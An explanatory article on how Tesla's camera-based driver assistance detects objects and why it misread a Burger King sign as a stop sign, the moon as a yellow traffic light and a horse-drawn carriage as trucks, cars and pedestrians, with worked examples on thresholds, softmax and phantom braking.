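# Tesla's viral perception errors: the Burger King sign, the moon and the horse-drawn carriage

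## How a Tesla recognized lights, signs and vehicles in 2020–2022

Tesla's driver-assistance software works mainly from camera images. Between 2020 and 2022, three widely shared videos showed it misclassifying ordinary things. In June 2020, a Burger King advertisement showed a Tesla slowing down for a restaurant sign that the software had classified as a stop sign. In July 2021, a Tesla owner posted a video of a low moon that appeared on the car's screen as a yellow traffic light. In August 2022, a video from inside another Tesla showed the screen displaying a horse-drawn carriage as a truck, a car and a pedestrian in turn. People often share the three examples together, but the Burger King case dates from the first months of a new feature. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, has based an argument on driving errors of this kind.

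Tesla sold several grades of driver assistance. Autopilot, the basic system, steers and controls speed while a human supervises. Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable paid package, also required a supervising driver in these cars, despite its name. Both depend on classifiers, which are programs (here, trained neural networks) that assign all or part of an image to a category. The driver can see some of the results in the visualization, an on-screen drawing of the car's surroundings.

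### From camera image to detected object

Much of what outsiders know about the system comes from a talk by Andrej Karpathy, then head of Tesla's vision team, at the company's AI Day in August 2021. According to a transcript by the blogger pharath, eight cameras around the car supplied the images. Karpathy first described an older design, in which the network processed one image of 1280 by 960 pixels at a time, with new images arriving about 36 times a second.

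The first part of the network, the backbone, turns the image into features, which are numerical summaries at several scales. Fine-scale features describe the detail of small patches, and coarse ones cover most of the scene. A further stage mixes the scales, which lets context influence the classification, at least statistically. Karpathy gave the example of a small patch that might or might not be a car. If the coarse features place it at the vanishing point of a highway, a car becomes more likely.

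After the backbone, the network splits into "heads", one for each task, such as finding cars, recognizing traffic lights or predicting lanes. Tesla named this design HydraNet. The object detection head lays a grid over the image and predicts, yes or no, whether there is an object such as a car at each position, along with attributes such as its size and type. Karpathy compared it to YOLO, a family of object detectors. These detectors normally compute a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each candidate and keep only the candidates above a chosen threshold. The score does not necessarily match how often the classifier is right. A network can give a score of 0.9 to a whole class of images and be wrong on most of them if the training data included nothing similar.

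The planning software needs each object's location in space as well as its label. Tesla's engineers first projected each camera's detections onto the ground and stitched them together, but small errors in estimated depth ruined the result. Their 2021 network instead took in all eight cameras' images at once and directly produced a three-dimensional "vector space" with positions for curbs, signs, lights and vehicles. Cameras don't measure distance, so the distances in this map are predictions. A 2022 Tesla patent by Musk, Sahai and Elluswamy, *Estimating object properties using visual image data*, describes one way to make them (this Musk is James Anthony Musk, not the chief executive). Tesla would train a network on camera images paired with radar or lidar measurements, and cars would then use it to estimate distance from images alone. The patent doesn't prove that any given car used this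 method.

Karpathy also described a newer network with a memory, which stored features from earlier moments so that it could keep track of a car that passed behind another one. A network that processed single frames lost the hidden car, and its prediction was very poor when half of the car came back into view.

The vector space then had two uses. The planner, which chose the car's path and speed, searched through possible maneuvers and picked one for safety, comfort and progress. The screen displayed parts of the same vector space to the driver. A wrong drawing is therefore evidence of a wrong detection, but a viewer can't tell from it what the planner did. For example, in December 2019 Tesla began drawing traffic lights and stop signs on the screen, and told owners that these drawings "will not stop the car", according to Electrek's *First look at Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving Sneak Preview'*.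 For some months, Teslas on Autopilot displayed stop signs but drove past them unless the driver braked.

Karpathy gave no thresholds and no full list of the categories, both of which would help in judging the three videos. He also described a design that had grown over about four years without saying which stages were in which customer software releases, so it is unclear how much of the 2021 network was already in the car that slowed for Burger King.

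### Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control

In April 2020, Tesla's cars went from drawing stop signs to braking for them. After a trial with owners who test early software, Tesla released Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control to its wider American fleet in update 2020.12.6, as the electric-car news site Electrek reported at the time. The feature was a beta, meaning Tesla considered it unfinished, and Tesla's *Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability* listed it as part of the FSD package. Owners who wanted it had to park and switch it on in the Autopilot menu, and it worked only while Autosteer or Traffic-Aware Cruise Control was active.

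The *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* chapter of a Model Y owner's manual describes how the car responded when it detected a light, sign or road marking. The screen displayed a message that one was coming up, the car slowed, and a red line on the visualization marked where it would stop. It did this for every light it detected ahead, including lights that were green or off. The driver could continue by pressing the drive stalk or tapping the accelerator, which turned the line gray and let the car resume its speed. The car responded to lights directly ahead, which appeared in bold on the screen, and ignored those off to one side, which appeared faded.

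By late June 2020, Tesla had relaxed its rule for green lights in the United States. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Traffic Light & Stop Sign Control Manual Updated* (2020) reported that a Tesla following another car through a green light could continue without a tap from the driver, as long as the driver's hands were on the wheel. The driver could cancel the system at any time by braking.

The current Model S edition of Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, which still carries the beta label, states that tapping the accelerator before the car has stopped at a stop sign does not count as permission to proceed. If the same rule applied in 2020, a driver could dismiss a phantom green light with a tap, but not a phantom stop sign.

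Tesla warned Model Y owners in the manual that the feature "may inaccurately detect a traffic light or stop sign" and slow the car unexpectedly, and it has kept the warning in later editions. Owners who filmed their first drives quickly ran into the problem. InsideEVs, another car news site, watched several of these videos and found that bridge overpasses and deactivated lights often caused trouble. A Tesla then mistook a Burger King sign for a stop sign, an error that Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot confuses Burger King for stop signs* attributed to the new feature.

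The feature used GPS and map data as well as cameras. But Tesla cautioned in its *Model 3 Owner's Manual* (2022) that even the latest maps leave out some lights and signs, and that the feature therefore "relies heavily" on the cameras. Relying on cameras rather than detailed maps was company policy. Karpathy told a research workshop in June 2020 that competitors such as Waymo drove on maps accurate to the centimeter, which they had to survey in advance and keep up to date, while a Tesla had to handle each intersection as if for the first time; Electrek's *Tesla admits its approach to self-driving is harder* (2020) quotes him at length. Letting the map overrule the camera wherever it showed no stop sign could have prevented the Burger King error, but the car would then have run every real stop sign missing from the map.

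### The detection threshold

A false positive is a detection of something that is not there, and a false negative is a failure to detect something that is. For a given network, reducing one usually increases the other, and engineers choose the balance when they set the confidence threshold.

Suppose a car passes 100 real stop signs and 10,000 other objects that are red or shaped like signs (the numbers here are invented). The network gives most of the real signs high scores and most of the other objects low ones, but the two sets of scores overlap. A faded sign behind a branch and a round red logo on a pole might both score 0.5.

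| Threshold | Real signs detected | Real signs missed | False stop signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80 | 20 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 95 | 5 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 99 | 1 | 150 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.3 lets the car detect nineteen more real signs but also adds 149 phantom ones. At the lowest setting, most of the stop signs the car detects are false. No threshold in the table cleanly separates real signs from phantom ones, so the engineers would need a network that distinguishes them better.

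Which row is best depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Data-Driven Confidence Model for ADAS Object Detection*, an engineering paper on driver-assistance systems (ADAS), notes that a missed object can cause an accident, while a false one causes "ghost-braking". It proposes combining camera, radar and tracking data into one confidence model and setting different thresholds for different regions around the car. For a supervised system that asks the driver to confirm, missing a stop sign seems much worse than slowing down needlessly, so Tesla had a reason to set its threshold low, but it is unknown whether it did. Tesla promised in the release notes that the feature would be "conservative" and slow down often at first, but this is weak evidence about the threshold because it also covers the planned slowing at green lights.

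Engineers can also make the software wait for a set number of consecutive detections before it assigns an attribute to an object. Tesla filed a patent application for such a rule in May 2023, after all three videos. Judging by the patent office's reply in Prosecution Insights' *Vision-Based System with Thresholding for Object Detection*, the attribute can be the object's category. A longer wait would suppress more flickering labels but delay the car's response to real objects.

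### Edge cases, heavy tails and brittleness

The threshold explains why a detector must make some errors, but to understand why it gets a particular object wrong, we have to look at the training data.

An input is out-of-distribution when it is unlike a system's training data in content, conditions or combination. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, illustrates this by representing training data as points on a plane, with one cluster from dry roads and another from wet ones. A damp road after rain falls between the clusters, and the system may arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet. A frozen or flooded road lies far outside both clusters, and the system has nothing to extrapolate from.

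Some inputs are harder to plan for because they belong to the world the engineers meant to sample but are too rare to have turned up in the sample. Koopman's example is a slippery patch of oil or sand on a dry road. He compares the problem to a lottery. Someone who studied a million Powerball tickets would probably find no million-dollar prize among them, though such prizes exist. Driving has a heavy tail, meaning a very large number of rare events that together happen too often to ignore.

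A scene can be hard to interpret even when every object in it is common. Any decent training set contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but the right behavior depends on how they are combined. A car should make an ordinary stop when a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, but if a construction worker is holding the pole, it must stay stopped until the worker turns the sign around. Koopman also asks how a self-driving car would classify a student with a large stop sign on a T-shirt, which is similar to asking how it would classify a restaurant logo.

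All of these are edge cases as Koopman defines them, meaning situations missing from the training data or under-represented in it, whether or not people find them unusual. His team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had left out rain and construction zones. Koopman accepts that, under this definition, any mistake the software makes is an edge case unless some equipment is defective. This helps assign responsibility, since a company can no longer dismiss an error as a freak event, but it explains almost nothing about the error. Calling the moon an edge case only repeats that the software got it wrong, and one still has to find out what the training data lacked.

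Brittleness is the tendency of a system that works well on familiar inputs to fail badly on slightly different ones. In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, the engineer Missy Cummings (2021) traced it to the way networks learn to perceive. She argued that a vision network learns from tens of thousands of images to associate certain patterns of lines and edges with a certain label. This is bottom-up processing, which starts from the sensor data. People also work top-down, using expectation to fill in what they can't see. A driver can infer the rest of a stop sign half covered by leaves, but a small change in the pattern can be enough to make the algorithm miss the sign. She cited an experiment in which four black and white stickers on a stop sign led a classifier to label it a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit sign.

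Her contrast is a little too sharp for the system Karpathy described, in which coarse features of the whole scene help to classify a small patch. Tesla had also worked on recognizing signs behind leaves. Stop signs were a surprisingly hard category because they vary so much in form and appearance, according to *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, an article on a talk Karpathy gave in February 2020. At the June workshop, he explained that engineers gathered a few images of stop signs behind foliage, trained a small classifier on them and sent it to customers' cars to find more.

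*System and Method for Obtaining Training Data*, a Tesla patent by Karpathy (2025) that goes back to a 2018 application, describes how a small classifier in the car can collect training images. A hundred or a thousand examples may be enough to train the classifier, because it works from features that the car's main network has already computed. It scores what the cameras record, and when a score passes a threshold, the car uploads the image. People label the uploads, and Tesla retrains the main network and sends the new version to the fleet.

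Cummings doubted that engineers could keep collecting enough data to solve the problem, since each new condition and each new sensor needs its own expensive collection. Koopman's heavy tail adds to this doubt because the supply of new conditions is, for practical purposes, infinite. Tesla's method is also limited because an engineer has to think of a case before the fleet can search for it, and until June 2020 there was no obvious reason to ask for pictures of Burger King signs.

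## A restaurant sign and the moon taken for traffic signals

### The Burger King sign

The Burger King error was on video before Burger King used it in an advertisement. Soon after Tesla released Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control in April 2020, an owner filmed his car approaching a roadside Burger King sign on a 40 mph road. The car started to slow, then continued, according to Business Insider's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* (2021). If the driver did nothing to make it continue, then most likely the sign grew larger in the camera image, the network had more detail, and the score for "stop sign" fell below the threshold. That is a guess from the car's behavior, because only Tesla could see the scores.

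The advertising agency Publicis Latvia said in its entry for the Cannes Lions advertising festival (2021) that it heard about the error in May 2020 and built a campaign from drivers' footage of it. The "Autopilot Whopper" promotion ran on June 23 from 9 a.m. Eastern time until just before midnight, or until the coupons ran out. Teslarati reported that drivers had to stop their "smart car" at a Burger King and post a photo or video with a hashtag, and the company would send them a code for a free burger.

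The promotion invited many Tesla owners to look for the error, but Electrek found that none of those who posted pictures had reproduced it. This is only weak evidence that the error was rare, since a picture of the car at the restaurant was enough to get the burger. The Next Web's *Burger King is exposing a Tesla Autopilot bug* (2020) left open whether the campaign could be believed, and called it irresponsible because it encouraged drivers to use their phones at the wheel.

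In July 2021, Business Insider reported that Tesla had fixed the problem in a later update, but it didn't name the update or describe a test. The report is plausible, since Tesla could have handled the sign the same way it handled stop signs behind leaves.

### A stop sign on a billboard

In April 2021, a Model 3 owner named Andy Weedman noticed that his car kept braking on a stretch of road with no stop sign. After a few drives he spotted a billboard reminding people to stop for school buses, which showed a stop sign next to a giant police officer, according to Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder*. In a second video he posted later, the car went from 35 mph to a full stop in the middle of the road with Autopilot on, Futurism reported.

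This was a worse error than the Burger King one. A closer view could correct that mistake by showing that the sign was a restaurant logo, but it would make a picture of a stop sign look even more like a stop sign.

Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, opened her *Science* article *AI's challenge of understanding the world* (Mitchell, 2023) with Weedman's billboard, calling it a case of "recognizing a stop sign but not its crucial context". She argued that people have internal models of the physical and social world that capture causes as well as correlations, and that they use these models to predict what will happen and to plan in unfamiliar situations. She thought the AI systems of the time lacked models this rich, and left open whether existing training methods could produce them. Huckins (2024), in *GPT-4 is all talk and not much understanding, says this AI expert*,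 reported that she used the example again, making the point that it has become easy to train a computer to recognize a red octagon.

The billboard clearly shows software failing to use context. It is weaker evidence that a car needs a humanlike model of the world to avoid the error, because a network could learn some of the context, such as the fact that real stop signs stand on poles near intersections, without understanding advertising. Jalopnik warned that simpler rules could be dangerous, because a car trained to ignore signs on billboards might also ignore a real sign standing in front of one.

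Nassi and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, built a check on context and tested it against fake road signs that they had projected onto surfaces. When a detector reports a sign, four small neural networks each examine one aspect of it:

- **Light:** whether the sign is as bright as a real one would be. A projected sign gives off more light than a painted one.
- **Context:** whether a sign belongs in that place. This network sees the surroundings with the sign itself cut out.
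- **Surface:** whether the sign's face looks realistic, or has a texture such as brick or leaves.
- **Depth:** how the parts of the image shift as the car moves, which gives a rough idea of their distance.

Another network combines the results and decides whether the sign is real. Using only the camera, the system caught 99.4% of the fakes in the test without rejecting any real signs. The lack of false positives partly addresses Jalopnik's worry, but the test used about five thousand images, and a fleet of cars passes far more signs than that. The researchers also collected their images at night. A printed billboard in daylight reflects light much as a real sign does, so the light check would probably be of little use against it, and the system would have to rely mostly on the context check.

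### The moon on the screen

On July 23, 2021, Tesla owner Jordan Nelson posted a video on Twitter and suggested that Elon Musk's team look into it. He wrote that his car "thinks the moon is a yellow traffic light and wanted to keep slowing ...". The moon was low and unusually yellow. In the 23-second version in The Independent's *Tesla autopilot system mistakes moon for traffic light, slowing car down*, yellow lights appear on the car's screen one after another, each seeming to come closer and then passing. Udayavani's *Tesla's Autopilot feature mistakes moon for yellow traffic light* (2021) counted thirteen of them.

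Some reporters blamed Autopilot and others blamed Full Self-Driving (FSD). Both were partly right, because Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control came with the FSD package but worked alongside Autopilot's basic steering and cruise control.

How much the car slowed down is less clear. Robitzki noted in *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Moon for Yellow Traffic Light* that it kept to a steady 64 mph in the video. Asked about this, Nelson said that it wasn't a firm slowdown but that he could feel a slight hesitation when a light appeared on the screen, according to SlashGear's *Tesla Autopilot System Thinks The Moon Is A Yellow Light*. Both can be true if each dip was too small or too short to change the displayed speed. Either way, the phantom lights had less effect than Tesla intended real ones to have. Perhaps each phantom disappeared before the planner could act on it, but we can't tell from the video.

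Another owner replied with a video of the same error, so the fault was not limited to Nelson's car. Business Insider also mentioned owners whose cars had classified the sun as a red light. Musk had not commented when Input published *Tesla's Autopilot thinks the moon is a big old traffic light*. SlashGear found no response from Tesla, and the AI Incident Database entry, *Tesla's Autopilot Misidentified the Moon as Yellow Stop Light*, doesn't include one.

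The lights on Nelson's screen moved toward the car and passed it, even though the moon got no closer. The simplest explanation is that the software placed each light at a fixed point on the road ahead, so the drawing approached as the car advanced. Once that light had passed, the moon was still in view, so the software detected a new one. This explanation is inferred from the drawings, not from Tesla's code.

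A video from the previous month fits the same explanation. In Futurism's *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?*, a Model 3 traveling at about 80 mph displayed a stream of traffic lights that seemed to fly out of the truck in front. The driver later revealed that the truck was carrying switched-off traffic lights. They stayed about the same distance ahead, as the moon appeared to, but the software again drew them as if they were fixed to the road. That assumption is sensible for nearly all traffic lights but fails for any light that keeps pace with the car. Here too, the car didn't brake hard.

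### What a single frame leaves out

The moon is about 3,474 km wide and on average 384,400 km away, so it spans an angle of 0.0090 radians, or about 0.52 degrees, in the sky. A traffic signal lens 30 cm wide spans the same angle from about 33 m away (0.30 / 0.0090).

In a single image, a low yellow moon can be the same size and color as a yellow traffic light 33 m ahead. If a camera spread 1,280 pixels across a 50-degree view (an assumed figure), both would be only about 13 pixels wide. In poor light, the dark housing around the traffic light's lens might not show up.

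The two look very different once the car moves. The table shows a real light, hanging 4 m above the camera, as a car approaches it at 30 m/s (67 mph).

| Time | Distance to the light | Width of the light | Height of the light above horizontal | Width of the moon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 100 m | 0.17° | 2.3° | 0.52° |
| 1 s | 70 m | 0.25° | 3.3° | 0.52° |
| 2 s | 40 m | 0.43° | 5.7° | 0.52° |

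In the first second, the traffic light appears to grow about 43% wider (100 / 70 ≈ 1.43) and rises in the driver's view, while the moon does neither. A traffic light that looked as wide as the moon at the start would be 33 m away, and the car would pass under it in 1.1 seconds.

Comparing consecutive images would not be enough to notice whether a light grows as the car approaches. At 36 images a second, the car moves 83 cm between images, and a light 100 m away grows by less than a twentieth of a pixel. The software has to compare images that are further apart, which requires some memory. Karpathy presented a network with such a memory a few weeks after Nelson's post, but it isn't known whether Nelson's car had it. The system seems to have judged each image more or less by itself, or given too little weight to what it had stored.

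A direct measurement of distance would also have shown that the moon was not a traffic light. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* explains that lidar measures distance by bouncing lasers off objects. A pulse aimed at the moon would return no usable echo. Estimating distance from camera images could even reinforce the error. A network that has learned the usual size of traffic lights might mistake a yellow disc 0.52 degrees wide for one and place it about 33 m away, a plausible distance for a traffic light.

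A map could help if it showed that the road was a freeway, where there are normally no traffic lights. Some of Musk's fans suggested giving the network data on the moon's path. This could work, though Input dismissed it as an excuse. A car with a clock and GPS can calculate where the moon is and discount any yellow light in exactly that direction, but this would not prevent other errors.

Motion and lidar would not have helped much with the Burger King sign, because it is a solid object beside the road and grows in the image as the car approaches, just as a stop sign does. The billboard is an intermediate case. Jalopnik estimated that the officer on it would have been 20 feet tall, so the stop sign was probably larger than life too, and software with a measurement of the distance to the billboard could have detected that the sign was too big.

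### Whether the inputs were out-of-distribution

Out-of-distribution inputs, meaning ones unlike the training data, might explain all these errors, but the moon would fit that explanation only in a narrow sense. Tesla trained its networks on images from cars that drive at night, so the moon must have been in many of them. Business Insider objected that the moon is "a constant — not an extreme case", and Robitzki asked how unusual it could be to drive with the moon overhead. A moon that was yellow, low and directly above the road would have been much rarer, so that combination may have been out-of-distribution.

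But the error may have another cause, which more training data would not fix. If the moon and a traffic light produce almost the same pixels, a classifier that works from one image can only go by which is more common, and a yellow disc above a road is usually a traffic light. It would make the same mistake however many moons it had trained on. More examples would help only if the surroundings distinguished the two, for instance if there was no pole or cable holding up the disc.

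The billboard and the truck are different because the software correctly recognized the stop sign on the billboard and the traffic lights the truck was carrying. *Tesla vs. Stoplights* (2021) notes that one could argue the computer was "doing it right". The unusual setting changed how a car should respond. Max Little, a mathematician quoted by Futurism, guessed that the truck scenario was missing from the training data, and took it as a sign that recording more data would probably never be enough for full autonomy. His guess is reasonable, but one truck is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion.

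The Burger King sign is the closest of the four to a plain classification error. The software mislabeled an ordinary object in its usual place, and pictures of that object were probably enough to correct the mistake.

### The cost of braking for nothing

None of these videos shows a crash. The best evidence on the danger of needless braking comes from an investigation into "phantom braking" that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened on February 16, 2022. It covered about 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) reports 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 to Tesla, with some overlap. Typically, a car on a fast road slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds with nothing in its lane, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Some of Tesla's data was consistent with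 a link to the company's switch in mid-2021 from combining radar with cameras to using cameras alone.

NHTSA identified no collisions. Tesla released updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022, and reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The agency closed the investigation on June 29, 2026, without requiring any action from Tesla. It cited a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but added that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect.

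A rough calculation shows why so many incidents could pass without a crash. If a car loses 15 mph over two seconds, a car behind it that keeps its speed gets about 7 m closer. A gap of 60 m, which is two seconds at highway speed, would shrink to about 53 m, but a gap of 10 m would shrink to about 3 m.

The investigation is less informative about phantom signs and lights. NHTSA did not sort the complaints by what the software had detected, and unlike Weedman's car, the cars in them typically did not come to a complete stop. A driver following Weedman would have had to stop as well.

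Business Insider ended its article on the moon by suggesting that it is "arguably safer" for a Tesla to recognize too many lights and signs than too few. This repeats the argument for a low detection threshold, and the complaints to NHTSA give it some support because drivers typically overrode the needless braking with the accelerator. The regulator has also investigated the opposite kind of risk. In October 2025 it opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving after more than 50 reports of traffic-safety violations, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

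The danger of a false stop depends on the road. Drivers expect the car in front to brake as they approach an intersection, but not on a highway, and InsideEVs warned in 2020 that a sudden stop in the middle of a busy highway "isn't safe". A driver who has pressed the accelerator to override a dozen false alarms may also press it at a real light without looking.

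## A horse-drawn carriage shown as a truck, a car and a pedestrian

### The video from outside Zurich

In August 2022, a Swiss YouTuber who calls himself RealRusty was in a Tesla Model Y outside Zurich, stuck behind a horse-drawn carriage. The people in the car couldn't pass, so they filmed the Tesla's screen with a smartphone. According to Business Insider's *Video appears to show a Tesla's Autopilot system confusing horse-drawn carriage*, the screen briefly displayed a car, a person, a person walking behind a car, a person walking behind a truck, and a truck alone. RealRusty also remembered a motorcycle at the start, and Automology's *Tesla Autopilot Thinks A Horse-Drawn Carriage is…a Truck* lists it first. At one point the truck on the screen spun around as if it were about to hit the Tesla head-on.

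The video had more than 600,000 views on Instagram by the time of WION's *Tesla autopilot feature mistakes horse carriage for a truck, netizens amused* (2022), and the story changed as it spread. Zee News' *Tesla autopilot confuses Amish horse buggy with a truck, amuses netizens* and Jacaranda FM's *Tesla confused by horse and carriage* both mentioned the Amish, a Christian community in North America known for traveling by horse and buggy. But RealRusty's TikTok caption, preserved in Brizuela's *See A Tesla Confuse A Horse And Buggy With A Huge Truck*, used the German word for a horse-drawn carriage, "#Tesla vs #Pferdekutsche". Tangermann's *Tesla Mistakes Horse and Buggy for Murderous Semi Truck* also placed the car near Zurich, based on the readouts on its screen. AI Incident Database's *Incident 398* dates the event to August 15, 2022, but its copy of the Business Insider article wrongly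 carries the year 2020.

Another account, the AI-generated summary of OECD's *Tesla FSD AI Misclassifies Horse-Drawn Carriage as Truck During Test Drive*, is almost certainly wrong in placing the error during a beta test of FSD. FSD Beta was Tesla's unfinished software for driving on city streets as well as highways. Musk had said it would reach Europe that summer, according to Tesmanian's *Tesla FSD Beta Should Be Available in Europe for LHD Cars*, but at the end of September its customers were still in the United States and Canada. InsideEVs' *Tesla To Expand FSD Beta Program Globally By Year's End* put their number at about 160,000. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla has been testing Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta in Europe with employees* reported that only Tesla employees were testing it in Europe, and nothing suggests that RealRusty was one of them.

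Europe had to wait because its authorities must approve a new feature first, while American regulators generally allow one unless a rule forbids it, as Fortune (2021) explained. The Netherlands gave the first European approval in April 2026, according to Reuters' *Tesla's supervised self-driving software gets Dutch okay, first in Europe* (2026). So the Model Y was most likely running Tesla's ordinary European software. It isn't clear whether Autopilot or the driver was steering at the time.

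### Why the label kept changing

A classifier with a closed label set has to choose from a fixed list of categories, whatever the camera records. A month after the video, *All Tesla FSD Visualizations and What They Mean* (Cristovao, 2022) listed everything the FSD Beta screen could display. The list included seven types of vehicle (motorcycles, sedans, minivans or SUVs, pickups, small trucks, tractor trailers and buses), pedestrians, bicycles and a dog, which also stood in for other animals of about that size. It had no horse or carriage. If RealRusty's car had a similar list, it had no correct image to display for a horse-drawn carriage.

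The last step of many classifiers is a formula called softmax, which turns raw scores into percentages. The network gives each category *i* a score *s*, and softmax computes

p_i = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_n))

where exp(s) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power s. The results always add up to 100%. Suppose a network knows only trucks, cars and pedestrians, and scores two camera images of the same carriage a moment apart (the scores here are invented).

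| | Truck | Car | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, first image | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Share, first image | 44% | 36% | 20% |
| Score, second image | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Share, second image | 39% | 43% | 18% |

For the first image the exponentials are 7.39, 6.05 and 3.32, which add up to 16.76, and 7.39 is 44% of that. In the second image the car's score has risen by 0.3, perhaps because a shadow moved or the road curved slightly. The carriage hasn't changed, but "car" now has the highest score, so a screen that displays only the winner switches from a truck to a car. Averaging the scores over a second or two would steady the picture, but the driver would still see the carriage shown as a truck.

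Softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, so 44% doesn't show whether the network recognizes the object. Subtracting 7 from each score in the first row gives −5.0, −5.2 and −5.8, but the shares are still 44%, 36% and 20%. The first set of scores might come from a distant van that looks somewhat like all three categories, and the second from something that looks like none of them, yet the percentages would be the same. An unfamiliar object can also get a very high percentage. If a carriage scored 6 for truck, 2 for car and 1 for pedestrian, softmax would give truck 98%.

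Detectors don't have to assign one of the listed categories, because they can also report that there is no object. Some score each category separately, so every score can be low. But if the software drops an object when no score passes the threshold, the carriage disappears from the screen, which is hardly better than showing it as a truck.

The example also leaves out that the software in the video changed its count of objects as well as its labels, since a person walking behind a truck is two objects. It may have been splitting the carriage into parts and matching each to a category, though only Tesla could confirm this.

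Igor Susmelj, a co-founder of the AI software company Lightly, shared the video as an example of how deep learning struggles with out-of-distribution data, meaning inputs unlike those in training. He wondered "how many carriages the model has seen during training" (ISusmelj, 2022). The number of carriages would matter less than their labels. If Tesla's labelers had ten thousand pictures of carriages but no category for them, they would have had to leave the carriages out or label them as something else. Training on carriages labeled as trucks would probably have stopped the flickering without correcting the error.

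### What the screen shows and what the car does

No report of the video mentions hard braking or a swerve, and according to RealRusty, the Tesla just followed the carriage. The AI Incident Database entry still lists "Tesla drivers and horse-drawn carriages" as the parties allegedly harmed. The OECD entry is more accurate, classifying the case as a hazard because nobody was hurt.

Cristovao also notes that the display doesn't correspond one-to-one with what the car can detect and use for its decisions. A network might have a category for which Tesla has made no drawing, and then the screen has to display something else. For example, *Tesla Vision renders cargo train bogies as semi-trucks on the center display*, by Ali, reports that an owner waiting at a crossing filmed the wagons going by on his screen as a line of semi-trucks. Musk agreed that Tesla should fix it, and called it a "fair point"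 when a follower suggested drawing any large truck-like object on a railroad track as part of a train. That rule would correct the picture without improving the network's vision. It would also make little difference to a waiting car, which should stay stopped whether the objects ahead are trucks or train wagons.

The spinning truck may have been partly a rendering error. For years, vehicles on Tesla's screens jumped and rotated in ways that the real ones did not. This largely stopped in October 2024. Klender (2024) reported in *Tesla just fixed a four-year-old bug with Full Self-Driving visualization* that Ashok Elluswamy, the director of Tesla's Autopilot software, said his team had "fixed a four year old bug in the rendering". A bug that old would have existed in August 2022, though it may not have affected the software in Swiss cars. The bug can't explain why the labels changed. The spin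 could also have happened without it, because a network that classifies a carriage as a truck has to estimate which end is the front, and there are few clues to this on a carriage.

To follow a carriage safely, a car mainly needs accurate estimates of the carriage's position, size and likely movement. Suppose the carriage is 40 m ahead, moving away at 10 km/h, and the Tesla is doing 50 km/h. The gap closes at 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s, so the car would reach the carriage in 3.6 seconds. The software can calculate this correctly even if it labels the carriage a truck or a sedan, provided that it gets the position and speed right.

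The wrong label matters when it distorts one of those estimates. If the planner treated the "truck" as coming toward the car at 10 km/h, it would calculate a closing speed of 16.7 m/s and only 2.4 seconds to impact, and might brake much harder than it needed to. If it used the pedestrian label, it would underestimate the width and might not leave enough room to pass the carriage. Overtaking would be riskier still if the software had measured the carriage but missed the horse in front, since the car could pull back in too early. A horse, unlike a truck, can also shy sideways at a passing car, and the correct label is the easiest way for software to take that into account.

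### Flagging unfamiliar objects

One remedy is to add a test for whether an object resembles anything in the training data. The test can use the overall level of the scores, which softmax discards, by taking the natural logarithm of the sum of the scores' exponentials. This gives 2.8 for the scores 2.0, 1.8 and 1.2, and −4.2 for the same scores lowered by 7, although softmax gives both sets the same percentages. Other tests measure how far an object's features are from those of the training examples. Software that flags a carriage as unfamiliar could then slow down, keep a larger gap or ask the driver to take over.

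Unfamiliar objects are rare, so even a good test for them raises mostly false alarms. If 10 of every 100,000 objects a car passes were unfamiliar, and the test caught 9 of them but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would raise about 1,009 flags, of which 9 would be right. A car that braked at every flag would phantom-brake more often than any Tesla in the regulator's files. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms but more misses, as it does with stop signs.

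These tests also fail on objects that resemble a familiar category. A carriage that scores 6 for truck would pass as a truck. Even a correct flag gives the planner little information, because it doesn't indicate the object's size or direction of travel.

Around the time of the video, Tesla was adding a generic drawing to its display for objects the software couldn't identify. Cristovao reports that from version 10.69.2, FSD Beta drew them as a pile of debris. The pile showed the driver that the car had detected something there, though it didn't match the object's shape.

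### Detecting occupied space

The other remedy is to detect objects without having to name them. Two months before the carriage video, Elluswamy (2022), in *[CVPR'22 WAD] Keynote* presented Tesla's "occupancy network" at a computer vision conference. The network divides the space around the car into small blocks, called voxels, and predicts the probability that each one is occupied.

Like the network Karpathy presented in 2021, the occupancy network uses current and earlier images from all eight cameras. For each region of space, it looks up the relevant features in every image and combines them, first at a coarse resolution and then at a finer one. Comparing several moments lets it predict how the occupied blocks are moving, which is called "occupancy flow". Without that prediction, the planner might brake for space that a moving car ahead is about to leave. Elluswamy said the network runs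 in under 10 milliseconds, which is less than the time between camera images.

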